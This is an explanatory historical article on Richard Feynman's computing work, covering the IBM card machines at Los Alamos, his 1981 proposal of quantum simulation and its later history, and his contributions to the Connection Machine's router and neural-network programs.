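# Richard Feynman's work on computing and machine intelligence

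## Who was Richard Feynman, and what did he do with the IBM machines at Los Alamos?

Richard Feynman (1918–1988) was an American theoretical physicist, best known for his work on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. He also worked with computing machines during the Second World War at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the atomic bomb. In the 1980s he lectured on the physics of computing and worked on a new kind of parallel computer.

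Feynman took his doctorate at Princeton in 1942 under John Wheeler. His thesis contained the beginnings of the path integral, a way of computing quantum probabilities. A quantum particle, unlike a thrown ball, has no single path. To find the probability that it gets from one place to another, Feynman's method adds up a contribution, called an amplitude, from every possible path between them. The amplitude is proportional to e^(iS/ħ), where S is the path's action (kinetic minus potential energy, added up over time) and ħ is a constant of nature. The squared size of the total gives the probability. To compute the sum, one divides the journey into short time steps and lets the particle be anywhere at each step. With 100 possible positions at each of ten intermediate moments, there are 10^20 paths to add up. Schweber (1986) writes in *Feynman and the visualization of space-time processes* that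 this sum over paths is only implicit in the thesis and became explicit in an article that Feynman wrote up in 1947. Schweber adds that Feynman regarded a complete and accurate statement of an algorithm as the theory itself.

Feynman reached Los Alamos early in 1943. After the war Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's Theoretical Division, secured him a post at Cornell. The guide to his papers in the Online Archive of California dates his move to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to 1951, and he held his chair there until he died. He shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics equally with Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger. *The Nobel Prize in Physics 1965* gives the official reason as their "fundamental work in quantum electrodynamics" and its consequences for the physics of elementary particles.

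### How the card machines computed

The theorists at Los Alamos had equations that nobody could solve exactly on paper, so they had to calculate numerical answers step by step. At first, people did all of this work on electromechanical desk calculators, in a group later known as T-5. Their job title was "computer", and most of them were women, many of them wives of scientists. Their first supervisor, Mary Frankel, wrote out each problem as a form with one row per operation.

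By the autumn of 1943 the group could not keep up. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, traces the solution to Dana Mitchell, who ran purchasing at Los Alamos and knew of an astronomy laboratory at Columbia University that used IBM office machines for calculations. Bethe had also seen the Columbia laboratory, and he ordered a set of the machines.

The IBM machines were electromechanical devices that read numbers from holes in punched cards, did one kind of operation, such as adding or sorting, and punched the result on a card. Companies leased thousands of them for accounting. Each card had 80 columns, and a hole's position in a column showed which digit it stood for. Los Alamos National Laboratory estimates that 62,000 cards hold roughly five megabytes, about as much as one phone photograph. The Los Alamos installation had eight core machines: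 three multipliers, a tabulator that added and printed, and four others for punching, copying, sorting and collating cards.

Archer shows what programming the machines involved with a simple calculation from a 1949 Los Alamos manual, finding the value halfway between two numbers, (a + b)/2. Even this took three machines and eleven steps. If a is 12 and b is 20, the reproducer reads 12 from one card and 20 from another, then punches both on a third card, along with a 5 in the last column. An operator carries the third card to the sorter, which merges it into the deck that needs the answer, and then carries the deck to the multiplier. The multiplier adds 12 and 20 to get 32, reads the 5, shifts it one decimal place to make 0.5, multiplies 32 by 0.5, and punches 16 on a new card. The 5 is needed because the standard multiplier could not divide, so it had to halve the sum by multiplying.

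The multiplier did those things in that order because of its plugboard, a removable panel of sockets that the operators connected with wires. The wiring determined which columns of the card supplied a and b and what happened to them next. One wire made the machine carry out this operation only on cards with a hole in column 11. A programmer therefore had to write both a flow sheet showing where the cards went next and a wiring diagram for the board, and a new operation often required a new board.

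A simulation repeated this sort of work in a loop. According to Lewis's *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), operators punched the starting conditions onto a deck of cards and fed the deck through the machines in sequence. Each full cycle took about a dozen machine steps and advanced the simulation by one small step in time, and the next cycle started from the new numbers. The main problem had one dimension of space and one of time, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Human Computers of Los Alamos* (2017). One can picture the deck as a row of points along a line, with each pass updating every point from its own numbers and those of its neighbours. The machines could not do all of the arithmetic. When a simulated wave met the boundary between two materials, the operators gave the numbers to the human computers, who did the calculations for the boundary and returned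 the results.

### From repairs to supervision

Feynman's official job was to lead a different group, T-4, which worked on diffusion problems. He became involved with the computing equipment by repairing it. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a reminiscence printed in 1976, he recalled that the desk calculators kept failing and had to go back to the factory, until a few scientists took the covers off, against the rules, and taught themselves the easier repairs. Lewis tells the same story and names Feynman's partner, the physicist Nicholas Metropolis. The two ran a repair service out of their shared office until Army recruits took over the work.

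Meanwhile, three people were writing the program for the IBM machines. Stanley Frankel (Mary's husband) and Eldred Nelson were physicists who had organised hand computing at Berkeley. Naomi Livesay was a mathematician who arrived in February 1944, having trained on IBM equipment for six months at an earlier job in Princeton. Lewis describes her as the only person at Los Alamos with formal training on the machines, and she was responsible for designing the plugboard programs.

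By March 1944 Frankel, Nelson and Feynman had a program but no machines, so they tested it with people. They filled a room with women at desk calculators and gave each of them a single operation. One only added, another multiplied, another cubed, and each passed her result to the next on an index card. This trial run revealed the mistakes in the program. Dividing the work this way was also much faster than having each person do every step, and according to Feynman it matched the speed predicted for the IBM machines.

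The IBM machines arrived on April 4, 1944. Because of secrecy, IBM could not know where they were going or send a crew to install them. The Army had instead assigned John Johnston, a drafted IBM maintenance man, who arrived two or three days after the machines. Without waiting for him, Feynman, Frankel and Nelson (whom Feynman called just "another fellow" in his account) assembled the machines from wiring blueprints. Johnston did the final tuning. Bethe later claimed that nobody outside IBM had assembled such machines before.

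Feynman then staged a race between the people computing by hand and the machines, which Archer presents as a check on the machines' results. The people kept up for about two days and then tired. The machines went on and finished the calculation in May, with correct results. Feynman leaves the race out of his reminiscence. There, his often-quoted remark that the IBM machines did not get tired but "the girls" did is about the March rehearsal, before there were machines to race against, though the US Department of Energy's *Computers* connects it to the race. The race does have other witnesses, since Lewis's account of the machines' first weeks draws on recollections by Bethe and Metropolis.

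In September 1944 the laboratory gave the IBM work its own group, T-6, with Nelson and Frankel as joint leaders. Frankel moved to another group in January 1945. According to Feynman, he had caught the "computer disease", the urge to play with the machine instead of using it. While the real work slowed drastically, Frankel was working out how to make a tabulator compute and print a whole table of arctangents in one operation, although the laboratory already had such tables. Lewis mentions a second reason for the move, that Frankel reportedly got on badly with the soldiers who ran the machines.

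Feynman says that he was asked to "take over the IBM group", and Schweber also says he was in charge of computing in the last phase of the project. Formally, however, Nelson remained leader of the group, T-6, with Metropolis as his deputy. Feynman took over Frankel's oversight of the calculations and reported to Nelson. Lewis gives Feynman's title as consultant to T-6, and he was still leading T-4. He was acting leader of T-6 only in April and May 1945, when Nelson was in hospital with a leg he had broken skiing.

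Bethe, in an interview with Web of Stories, called Feynman a wizard with the IBM machines. When IBM set up a second installation at Columbia in May 1945 to help with the overflow, Feynman went there to show IBM's staff how to wire their machines for the Los Alamos calculations.

### The speed-up of 1945

The machine operators were mostly soldiers of the Army's Special Engineer Detachment, with some members of the Women's Army Corps and some civilians. None had worked with punched cards before. Livesay trained them and supervised their shifts, which ran 24 hours a day, six days a week. Eleanor Ewing, a mathematician she had recruited, helped her from the summer of 1944.

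Feynman said the trouble was that nobody had told the soldiers what the numbers were for. He got permission, through the laboratory's director Robert Oppenheimer, to give them a lecture on the purpose of the work. "Complete transformation!" he recalled. The soldiers began working nights without supervision and inventing their own improvements. Feynman later held up Los Alamos as a model of how to organise a technical project.

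A deck of cards going round the room occupied one machine at a time and left the others idle, so the operators began to send a second problem, and sometimes a third, round behind the first. Each problem had cards of its own colour so that the decks would not get mixed up.

Suppose a pass takes an hour at each of three machines. With only one deck, a pass takes three hours, and each machine is idle for two of them. If three decks start an hour apart, all three machines stay busy, and the room completes three passes every three hours instead of one. Each deck still takes three hours per pass, so the coloured cards raised the number of problems finished per month without making any single problem finish sooner.

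Splitting one problem into parts, by contrast, can produce its answer sooner. The people who did calculations by hand in T-5 had worked this way from early on. Their supervisors broke a calculation into pieces, several people worked on the pieces simultaneously, and someone combined the results. Both arrangements are parallel computing, which means doing many parts of a calculation, or several calculations, at the same time on separate processors or machines.

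Feynman remembered three problems finished in the nine months before he took over and nine in the three months after, which he called nearly ten times as fast. Archer gives less than one problem a month before the change and twelve from April to July 1945. Both accounts put the later rate at three a month, but Feynman seems to have remembered too few problems from Frankel's period. Lewis counts eight finished by the end of 1944, or almost one a month since the machines arrived, which means output rose a little more than threefold. Running three problems together with the coloured cards could account for most of that increase. Eight problems in nine months, run one after another, took about five weeks each. With three running together and three finishing every month, each would have taken a little over four weeks, so the time per problem would hardly have changed.

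This arithmetic depends on Archer's account, in which the colours were introduced at the time of the jump. Lewis places them earlier in his account, before Ewing arrived in August 1944, and links them to a fall in the time per problem from three months to about three weeks. But his three months is the time for the first problem, so it is a poor baseline for the rest. The 1944 totals also fit Archer's date better, because a group already running two or three problems at once should have finished more than eight. New equipment helped as well. From November 1944 the group had special multipliers that could take three numbers at a time, and two of them could divide, which removed some of the handwork from each pass. Even with these machines, the group completed no simulations in March 1945.

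The lecture's effect is harder to judge. The evidence is Feynman's own story and the recollection of his friend Theodore Welton, reported by Schweber, that people worked remarkably hard for Feynman because he always explained the problem to them. Archer dates the lecture "probably in April 1945", apparently because output rose sharply then, so the date is not independent evidence that the lecture caused the rise. Lewis points out that nobody gave the people computing by hand the same explanation, and that they kept working until the end of the war.

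Feynman's fame has helped him get credit for the coloured cards, but accounts differ on who devised them. The Department of Energy credits Feynman, Lewis credits the soldiers, and Archer says the operators found the improvements once they knew what they were working on. Feynman wrote only that "we figured a way". In *Richard P. Feynman*, a profile published by the laboratory, Templeton (2023) credits him with cutting the time for each calculation from three months to under three weeks, but also quotes Lewis on Livesay, who programmed the machines and led their operators. Feynman mentions neither Livesay nor Ewing in his account of the IBM group, and he called the operators "my boys". Archer lists twenty operators, at least five of them women, and thinks his list is incomplete. It includes John Kemeny, who later co-invented the programming language BASIC.

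Shortly before the bomb test of July 1945, the physicist Robert Christy wanted results for the final design in about a month. The group was finishing nearly two problems a month, so he reasoned that each must take two or three weeks. Feynman told him it was impossible because each problem took much longer, and the group kept up that rate only by running problems in parallel. Then he reconsidered and asked the operators whether they could do it if they cleared everything else off the machines, and they said they would try.

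While Feynman was away for three days during the run, the operators found a way to repair mistakes without stopping. An error on one card spoiled only its neighbours on the next pass, and a few more cards on the pass after that. So the operators left the main deck of about fifty cards running and made up a separate deck of ten from the cards around the mistake. The short deck went round faster, caught up with the long one, and supplied correct cards to replace the spoiled ones, which saved time. Feynman came back to find white, blue and yellow cards going round and assumed that the operators had broken the one-problem rule, but the colours were all parts of a single problem. The operators were correcting an error in the correction deck when he walked in. They told him to get out and wait for the explanation, and they finished in time.

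## What did Feynman argue in "Simulating Physics with Computers"?

At Los Alamos, Feynman had used machines to approximate solutions to equations he trusted. In a 1981 talk, "Simulating Physics with Computers", he asked whether a computer could do exactly what nature does. The talk appeared in a physics journal in 1982 and became one of the founding texts of quantum computing. A quantum computer is a computer whose parts obey quantum mechanics and whose state can combine many possibilities at once.

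### How he came to the question

Feynman (1982), in *Simulating Physics with Computers*, credited his entire interest in the subject to Edward Fredkin. Fredkin had dropped out of Caltech, learned about computers in the Air Force, made a fortune from a company that sold film scanners, and become a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He met Feynman in 1962, when he and the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky had a free evening in Pasadena. According to Hey (1999), in *Richard Feynman and computation*, the two visitors more or less invited themselves to Feynman's house and stayed until the early hours.

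In an interview for *The Birth of Quantum Computing*, a 2021 history of the field, Fredkin recalled that Feynman showed his visitors a notebook with about fifty pages of mathematics. Feynman, his colleague Murray Gell-Mann and a graduate student had each done the same calculation and got three incompatible results. Feynman wanted to know whether they could do something about it.

Fredkin spent the 1974–75 academic year at Caltech. Under their agreement, Feynman taught him quantum mechanics and he taught Feynman about computers. Fredkin wanted to find a computer simulation of physics. Feynman thought this was an excellent programme, but in what he called "interminable arguments" he insisted that it had to deal with quantum mechanics. Fredkin also worked that year on reversible computing, in which a machine can undo every step because the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs.

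In 1980 Fredkin decided to hold a conference on physics and computing, and he asked Feynman to give the keynote speech because a famous name would attract others. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, and Tommaso Toffoli, a member of Fredkin's group, helped him organise it. About fifty people met from May 6 to 8, 1981, at Endicott House, a mansion near Boston owned by MIT. Fredkin remembered that Feynman had at first refused to speak about computers and physics, saying they had nothing to do with each other, and then told the audience he had changed his mind. The printed talk, which opens with Feynman saying that he doesn't know what a keynote speech is, contains no such announcement.

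### The rules he set

Feynman began with the universal computer, a machine that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Since all universal computers can do the same computations, he could choose which kind to use. He wanted one in which each part connects only to the parts near it, because physical influences also pass from place to place. His example was a cellular automaton, a grid of simple cells, each of which changes state by a fixed rule that depends only on its neighbours.

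The best-known cellular automaton is Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1969. Each cell is either live or empty. At each step, an empty cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and every other cell becomes or stays empty. With a large enough grid and the right starting pattern, Life can carry out any computation. The card simulations at Los Alamos had also updated each point from its neighbours.

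Feynman then set two conditions. The simulation had to be exact, which ruled out numerical approximations of the kind he had supervised during the war. The size of the computer could also grow only in proportion to the volume of space and time it simulated, so doubling that volume could not require an exponentially larger computer.

Feynman reasoned that if exact simulation is possible, the known laws of physics must be wrong. A computer can do only a finite number of operations for each finite region, while physicists normally treat space as continuous, so that even a tiny region contains infinitely many points. One could replace continuous space with a lattice of separate points and let time advance in jumps, which would have to be shorter than about 10^-27 seconds to agree with experiments. On a lattice, however, the speed of light would depend slightly on its direction, and experiments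 put tight limits on such effects. Feynman enjoyed this kind of problem because it might suggest new physics. Apart from the need to make everything discrete, he saw no difficulty in principle with simulating classical (pre-quantum) physics.

### Why storing a quantum state breaks the rules

Quantum mechanics describes a system with numbers called amplitudes, one for every arrangement its parts could be in. A particle with two possible states needs two amplitudes, two such particles need four, and n of them need 2^n. Fifty particles need about 10^15 amplitudes, which would fill about 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each, and 100 particles need about 10^30. Doubling the number of particles squares the number of amplitudes, but Feynman's rule allows the computer only to double in size.

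Feynman counted the possible arrangements of particles that can each sit at any of N points in space. R particles have N^R arrangements, or roughly N^N if R is about as large as N.

He pointed out that ordinary probability has the same problem. If 50 coins sit in a row and each toss depends partly on how the neighbouring coins last landed, a complete table of probabilities for the row would also have 2^50 entries. But a computer with a source of random numbers can toss 50 simulated coins according to the local rules, and it will produce results with the right frequencies without ever calculating the probabilities. Repeating the run many times shows how often each result comes up, and anyone who cares about only three of the coins can ignore the rest.

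So the size of the table doesn't by itself show that an ordinary computer can't simulate quantum mechanics. Feynman saw two possible solutions. One was to build the computer from quantum parts, and the other was to find a way for an ordinary computer to imitate quantum mechanics by making random choices, as it can with the coins.

### A computer made of quantum parts

Feynman introduced the quantum computer as something "you might call a side-remark". A machine that follows quantum mechanics does not have to store amplitudes separately, because the state of 50 two-state parts already has 2^50 of them. The machine's size therefore only needs to grow in proportion to the size of the system it simulates.

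Feynman conjectured that a suitable class of quantum machines could imitate any quantum system, including the physical world. He wanted to find a "universal quantum simulator", the counterpart of the universal computer. His guess was a lattice in which every site has just two basic states, occupied and unoccupied, and interacts only with nearby sites. Three operations are enough to describe what happens at a site: emptying it, filling it, and checking whether it is occupied. Physicists now call such a site a qubit, a word that dates from 1995.

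Feynman was almost certain that this lattice could imitate any system of Bose particles, such as photons, the particles of light. He was unsure about Fermi particles, such as electrons, and left that question open. Swapping two identical Bose particles leaves the amplitude unchanged, but swapping two identical Fermi particles flips its sign. Operations on separate sites of the lattice don't produce this minus sign by themselves, so the simulator has to track it another way. One method is to count the occupied sites between the two particles, but then the simulation is no longer purely local. Feynman said that finding the universal class was probably rather simple, but that he hadn't done it.

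### Can an ordinary computer do it by chance?

This was the question Feynman cared about more. Preskill (2018), in *Feynman After 40*, notes that it takes up about half the talk.

An ordinary computer that works by chance needs ordinary probabilities, so Feynman tried to rewrite quantum mechanics in terms of them. He used a particle with spin, which is either up or down when measured along any axis. He gave the particle two labels at once, for its spin along the z and x axes, and assigned a number to each combination.

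| | x up | x down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| z up | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| z down | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

The totals on the right are the correct probabilities for a measurement along z, and the totals at the bottom are correct for x. For the y axis, the two entries where the labels agree, 0.6 and 0.2, add up to 0.8, the probability of spin up, and the other two add up to 0.2. These six probabilities are all positive, and they describe a possible particle whose spin points between the x and y axes.

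But the entry for z up and x down is −0.1. No experiment reveals this number because, under quantum mechanics, no one can measure the spin along both axes at once. A computer that imitated the particle by picking one of the four combinations would have to pick this one minus 10% of the time. The equations for how such numbers change over time had the same form as those for the coins, but they also contained negative "probabilities", which Feynman did not know how to simulate.

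Feynman used an experiment with pairs of photons to show why a better table would not remove the negative entries. An atom emits two photons in opposite directions, and each passes through a calcite crystal, which sends it along one of two paths, "ordinary" (O) or "extraordinary" (E). An observer at each end can turn the crystal to any angle. Quantum mechanics predicts, and experiments confirm, that the two results match with probability cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the crystals. The results always match when the crystals are at the same angle, match 3/4 of the time at 30°, and never match at right angles.

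Now suppose a local classical machine produces these results. The result at one end can't depend on the angle the other observer chooses, yet the results always match when the angles are the same. The only way to guarantee this is for each photon to carry a fixed result for every angle, with both photons in a pair carrying the same list. The list can change from one pair to the next.

On any one list, the results at 0° and 90° must be opposite, because turning a crystal by 90° swaps its two paths. The result must therefore change in at least one of the three 30° steps from 0° to 90°, so at most two of the three neighbouring pairs can match. For example, the results O, O, E, E at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° have two matches, and O, E, O, E has none. From 90° to 180° the same pattern repeats with O and E exchanged. If one observer picks an angle at random and the other sets a crystal 30° further round,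 their results can agree at most 2/3 of the time, whatever mixture of lists the machine uses, but the correct figure is 3/4.

This rules out a local classical imitation of quantum mechanics, but it doesn't prove that classical simulation must be slow. A program that knows both angles can reproduce the photon results with very little computation. It chooses O or E for the first photon at random and gives the second photon the same result with probability cos²θ. It breaks Feynman's rules only because the calculation for one photon uses the angle at the other end.

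The evidence about speed comes from the count of amplitudes, which applies only to programs that store all of them. A cleverer program might store fewer. According to *The Birth of Quantum Computing*, quantum computers are believed to be more efficient, but nobody has proved it. Still, Hangleiter (2026) writes in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* that researchers are as certain as they could be that no classical computer can simulate quantum systems efficiently in general.

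Feynman did not consider the matter closed. He suggested that the future might affect the present, or that observers might not choose their angles freely, since they and the photons come from the same universe and share a past. He also mentioned the idea that every possible outcome happens in its own world, but said he was "not very happy with it". Attempts to make computers understand language had shown how badly people understood language, and he hoped that thinking about computers would do something similar for quantum mechanics.

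### Who had the idea first?

The photon argument is a version of a theorem that the physicist John Bell published in 1964. Feynman never mentioned Bell, and Hey points out that the paper contains no references.

The proposal for a quantum computer also had predecessors. In 1980 the American physicist Paul Benioff published a quantum-mechanical model of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical description of a computer. He also presented his work at Endicott House. Landauer (1994) wrote in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding* that he had tried to describe such a machine himself and become "hopelessly bogged down" before Benioff saw how to do it. He admired the version Feynman later developed, but added, "Unfortunately, Feynman failed to cite Benioff." Landauer had his own stake in the history, but Hey, who edited Feynman's lectures on computing, agrees that Feynman's casual attitude to references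 deprived both Landauer and Benioff of some of the credit they deserved. Hey added some of the missing references when he prepared the lectures for print.

In the Soviet Union, R. P. Poplavskii had argued in 1975 that classical computers could not simulate quantum systems, and estimated that a calculation for one molecule of methane would need 10^42 grid points. In 1980 the mathematician Yuri Manin called for a theory of "quantum automata", because a quantum system has far more possible states than a classical one. Both wrote in Russian, and few people in the West knew of their work.

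Benioff therefore has the best claim to the first model of a quantum computer, and Manin saw before Feynman why such a machine might be powerful. Benioff's machine, however, did the work of an ordinary computer. Feynman proposed using a quantum computer to simulate quantum systems, which ordinary computers seemed unable to do, and asked whether a single design could simulate all of them. He also had an audience at the 1981 conference, which *The Birth of Quantum Computing* treats as the field's birthplace partly because the Soviet papers led to no comparable meetings or investment.

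### From the conjecture to working machines

Feynman's next work on the subject, *Quantum Mechanical Computers* (1985), was closer to Benioff's. In it, he asked what limits the laws of physics place on computers and described a machine made entirely of two-state quantum objects. Some of these objects form a register that holds the data. Others form a row of sites, only one of which is occupied at a time. The occupied site is a cursor that shows how far the program has progressed.

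The machine's Hamiltonian, the expression for its energy that determines how it changes over time, has a term for each step of the program. Each term moves the cursor forward one site and performs one logical operation on the register. Quantum mechanics requires every term to have a partner that moves the cursor back and undoes the operation, so every step must be reversible. The cursor can travel in both directions along the row, like a wave, but if someone finds it at the last site, the register holds the finished answer. Nobody has to control the steps from outside, since the Hamiltonian stays the same throughout.

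The 1985 article came from a talk Feynman gave the year before, and Preskill notes that the talk did not mention any advantage in simulating quantum systems. John Hopfield, who taught a computing course with Feynman, recalled that Feynman had never suggested that quantum computers could outdo classical ones as problems grew. Preskill replies that the 1981 talk shows Hopfield's recollection is wrong. The computer scientist Gerald Sussman also remembered Feynman saying over lunch that quantum computing would help simulate quantum systems more effectively.

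The British physicist David Deutsch generalized the idea in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). He proposed as a principle of physics that a universal machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. An ordinary Turing machine can't perfectly simulate classical physics, because the machine is discrete and classical physics is continuous. Feynman had met the same mismatch and considered changing the physics. Deutsch instead changed the machine, describing a quantum version of the universal computer.

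In 1996 the American physicist Seth Lloyd proved Feynman's conjecture for quantum systems with local interactions. In nature all the interactions act at the same time. In Lloyd's method, the quantum computer applies each interaction in turn for a very short time, then repeats the round until it has covered the period it is simulating. Applying the interactions in turn gives a slightly different result from applying them together, but the error shrinks as the steps get shorter. In the simplest version, doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the error. The number of operations doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the system. The simulation is approximate, to whatever accuracy the user chooses, whereas Feynman had asked for an exact one.

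Quantum computers now run such simulations, but it is hard to establish when they beat ordinary computers. Xu, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *QSim-Arena*, describe quantum and classical methods as competing and both still improving. A well-known IBM experiment used 127 qubits to simulate a grid of interacting spins. Better classical methods later matched it, and *Quantum Advantage* (2026) concludes that the experiment did not establish a clear advantage. Many of these classical methods use tensor networks, which store a quantum state in compressed form and work well when its parts are not too strongly linked.

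Another IBM experiment simulated the Fermi–Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the sites of a lattice and repel each other when they share a site. The simulation took 166 seconds. The quantum processor was first estimated to be about 3,000 times as fast as the available classical methods, and later about 500 times. *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models'* (2026) then showed how to run the same simulation classically in less time than the quantum processor took.

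Hangleiter argues that quantum computers have beaten classical ones at sampling the output of random quantum programs. He calls that task nearly useless, and fewer than half of the researchers he informally polled thought that anyone had achieved a quantum advantage. For the simulation of physics, the strongest recent claims include two-dimensional Fermi–Hubbard experiments on 56 trapped-ion qubits and on 72 superconducting qubits. Xu and colleagues list both as reported to be beyond exact classical simulation, but a good classical approximation might still match them. These experiments simulate electrons, the kind of particle that Feynman was not sure two-state sites could imitate.

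## What did Feynman contribute to the Connection Machine?

In the summer of 1983, two years after his talk on simulating physics, Feynman went to work for Thinking Machines Corporation, a new company near Boston. It was building the Connection Machine, a non-quantum computer in which about 64,000 very simple processors worked on the same problem at the same time. Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, had invented the machine.

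*Richard Feynman and the Connection Machine* is the main account of Feynman's work on the project. Hillis, who founded the company that built the machine, wrote it as a tribute to his friend. It came out in February 1989, a year after Feynman died. Decades later, Hillis retold some of the stories with different details. His doctoral thesis, which he finished while the company was building the machine, provides a check on the technical stories.

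### How he joined

Hillis wanted a computer fast enough for commonsense reasoning. His thesis, *The Connection Machine* (1985), gives the example of asking a computer whether a dropped apple will fall. Some artificial intelligence programs stored such knowledge as a web of concepts with labelled links between them. An ordinary computer followed the links one at a time and could take hours to answer. Hillis planned to give every concept its own small processor and memory, so the machine could follow many links at once. He hoped for a million processors.

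Feynman's son Carl was one of the undergraduates who helped with the project. According to the memoir, Hillis got to know Feynman through Carl. But in *Oral History of William Daniel (Danny) Hillis II* (Hendrie, 2008), Hillis said he first met Feynman at Fredkin's conference on physics and computing. He said Feynman then suggested he look up Carl, who was starting at MIT the next year. The conference took place in 1981, but according to the memoir Carl was studying at MIT by the late 1970s, so at least one of these details is wrong.

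In the spring of 1983, Hillis told Feynman over lunch that he was starting a company to build the machine. Feynman called it the "dopiest" idea he had ever heard and agreed to spend the summer at the company. In *Richard Feynman and Thinking Machines*, a 2016 recording, Hillis gives the word as "kookiest" and says he had come to ask for a Caltech student. In this version, Feynman recommended someone who didn't know much about computers but was "nuts enough to do this", and then gave his own name. The 2008 interview includes a similar joke, but the memoir doesn't.

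Feynman turned up the day after the company was incorporated and asked for an assignment. Hillis suggested that he advise on scientific uses of parallel computing. Feynman said that sounded like "a bunch of baloney" and asked for something real to do, so Hillis and his colleagues sent him out to buy office supplies. While he was gone, they decided to have him analyse the router, the part of the machine that carried messages between processors, because it worried them most.

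He also gave Hillis, who had never managed a large group, a plan from Los Alamos for organising the company. The plan was to make an expert the group leader in each technical area and to hold a regular seminar with outside speakers.

### Twenty wires each

A million processors form about 500 billion pairs, far too many for each pair to have its own wire, so Hillis chose a 20-dimensional hypercube. Each processor has a 20-digit binary address, which is long enough because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. A wire connects two processors only if their addresses differ in exactly one digit. Each processor therefore has 20 wires, and a message can get from any processor to any other in at most 20 steps by correcting one digit at a time.

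Tamiko Thiel, who designed the machine's physical form, had trouble picturing the hypercube that connected its chips. Thiel recalls that Feynman said it was easy and drew two chips with a line between them. He joined two of these lines at their ends to make a square, and two squares to make a cube. Joining two cubes at their matching corners gives a four-dimensional hypercube, and so on. Each step doubles the number of chips and adds only one wire to each chip. Thiel turned his description into a drawing of a cube made of cubes, which went onto the company's T-shirt. She recounts in *The Richard Feynman and CM-1 T-shirt Memorial Photo shoot* that the drawing also inspired the machine's shape.

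The first model, the CM-1, was smaller than the original plan. It had 65,536 processors, 16 to a chip, and the 4,096 chips were connected as a 12-dimensional hypercube. Each processor handled one bit at a time, so adding two eight-digit binary numbers took eight steps. All the processors received the same instruction at once, and each could carry it out or stay idle.

### Seven buffers or five?

Every message in the CM-1 carried a 12-digit address, with a 1 for each dimension whose wire it still had to cross and a 0 for the others. A message with the address 000001000100 had two wires left to cross.

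The routers went through the 12 dimensions in turn. For each dimension, a chip's router looked for a message with a 1 in that position, sent it across the wire, and changed the 1 to a 0. When only zeros remained, the message had reached the right chip. In an empty network, one round of 12 steps could deliver any message.

With thousands of messages in the network, two on the same chip often needed the same wire. The one that had been there longer went first. The other could still cross other wires during that round, but had to wait until the next round to use this one. Between rounds, the chip kept its undelivered messages in buffers, small areas of memory that took up space on the silicon. The company wanted Feynman to find out whether it had allowed enough buffers.

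Feynman sat in the woods behind the company's mansion and traced the circuits with pencil and paper. At the end of the summer he presented his answer as a set of partial differential equations, which physicists use for things that change smoothly, such as heat. One of his variables was the average number of 1s in a message address. In a single address this number changes in whole steps, but the average over thousands of messages changes almost smoothly.

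The memoir doesn't print the equations, but a simpler calculation in the thesis shows why counting 1s is useful. A random address contains six 1s on average, so a typical message crosses six wires. In one round, each of the 4,096 chips can send one message along each of its 12 wires, for a total of 49,152 crossings. The network can therefore deliver at most about 8,192 random messages per round, or two per chip, however many buffers it has.

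The engineers had worked through the possible cases one by one and concluded that each chip needed seven buffers. Feynman calculated that five were enough, but the company kept seven to be safe. By the following spring, the chip had turned out slightly too big to manufacture, and the only remedy was to cut the buffers to five. The company did so, relying on his equations. The machine ran its first program, Conway's Life, in April 1985. Hillis concluded that Feynman had been right, and retellings such as *A Dopey Idea* say the same.

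But in his thesis, submitted on May 3, 1985, Hillis wrote that the CM-1 had seven buffers. He may have written that chapter before the change and never updated it, or the memoir may be mistaken. In the acknowledgements, he credits Lyman Hurd with analysing the router and thanks Feynman only for teaching him "something about what is important and what is not". Feynman could still have worked on the router, since several people did, and Thiel also remembers him helping to design the network. However, the story of the five buffers depends on the memoir.

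Even if the machine had five buffers per chip, its working would be weak evidence for the equations. When a chip's buffers filled up, the router sent the extra messages out over any free wires, even if that took them a step away from their destinations. Stanfill (1987) describes the same rule in a company report, *Communications Architecture in the Connection Machine System*. *Performance of Hypercube Routing*, a study of such networks, describes this kind of deflection as a way to avoid the need for buffers. With too few buffers, a Connection Machine would have slowed down but still delivered messages. A proper test would compare its speed with five buffers and with seven under the same traffic. Stanfill reports that the machine could deliver 65,536 messages, one for each processor, in 800 microseconds, which shows that the router was fast but not whether two more buffers would have made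 it faster.

In the 2008 interview, Hillis described a more ambitious result. He said Feynman proved that every message would arrive by showing that the total number of 1s falls to zero. Feynman solved the equations on a TRS-80, a home computer from Radio Shack. Equations for averages can show that traffic drains overall, but they can't guarantee that every message arrives. The thesis also treats a closely related question as open. Without detours, at least one message gets closer to its destination in every round, which limits the total delivery time. Detours break that argument, and Hillis left the matter as "an unsolved problem". The memoir's claim that five buffers were enough for the router to run well is easier to believe.

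### Programs for a machine that did not exist yet

Feynman invited his Caltech friend John Hopfield, who had published a new kind of neural network in 1982, to speak at the first company seminar. A neural network is a set of simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by training rather than by a programmer. Hopfield's network stores patterns and recalls the one closest to its input. Each unit is either on or off. It adds up the strengths of its connections to the units that are on, and switches on if the total is high enough. If the input is a smudged letter A, the units keep updating until they settle into the stored A.

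Feynman worked out how to run a Hopfield network on the Connection Machine, using one processor for each unit and storing that unit's connection strengths in the processor's memory. Every unit does the same calculation with different numbers, which suited a machine that gave all its processors the same instruction. Hillis wrote that the program would keep every processor busy and run hundreds of times faster than on a conventional computer.

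Memory would have limited a Hopfield network on the CM-1. Each processor had 4,096 bits, enough for about 500 connections at eight bits each, while in a standard Hopfield network every unit connects to every other. In *Danny Hillis interview* (Thiel, 2016), Hillis said the company later had neural networks that could recognise a hammer or a pair of pliers, but called them "pretty crude". He said the networks that finally worked well ran on computers thousands of times faster than the biggest Connection Machines.

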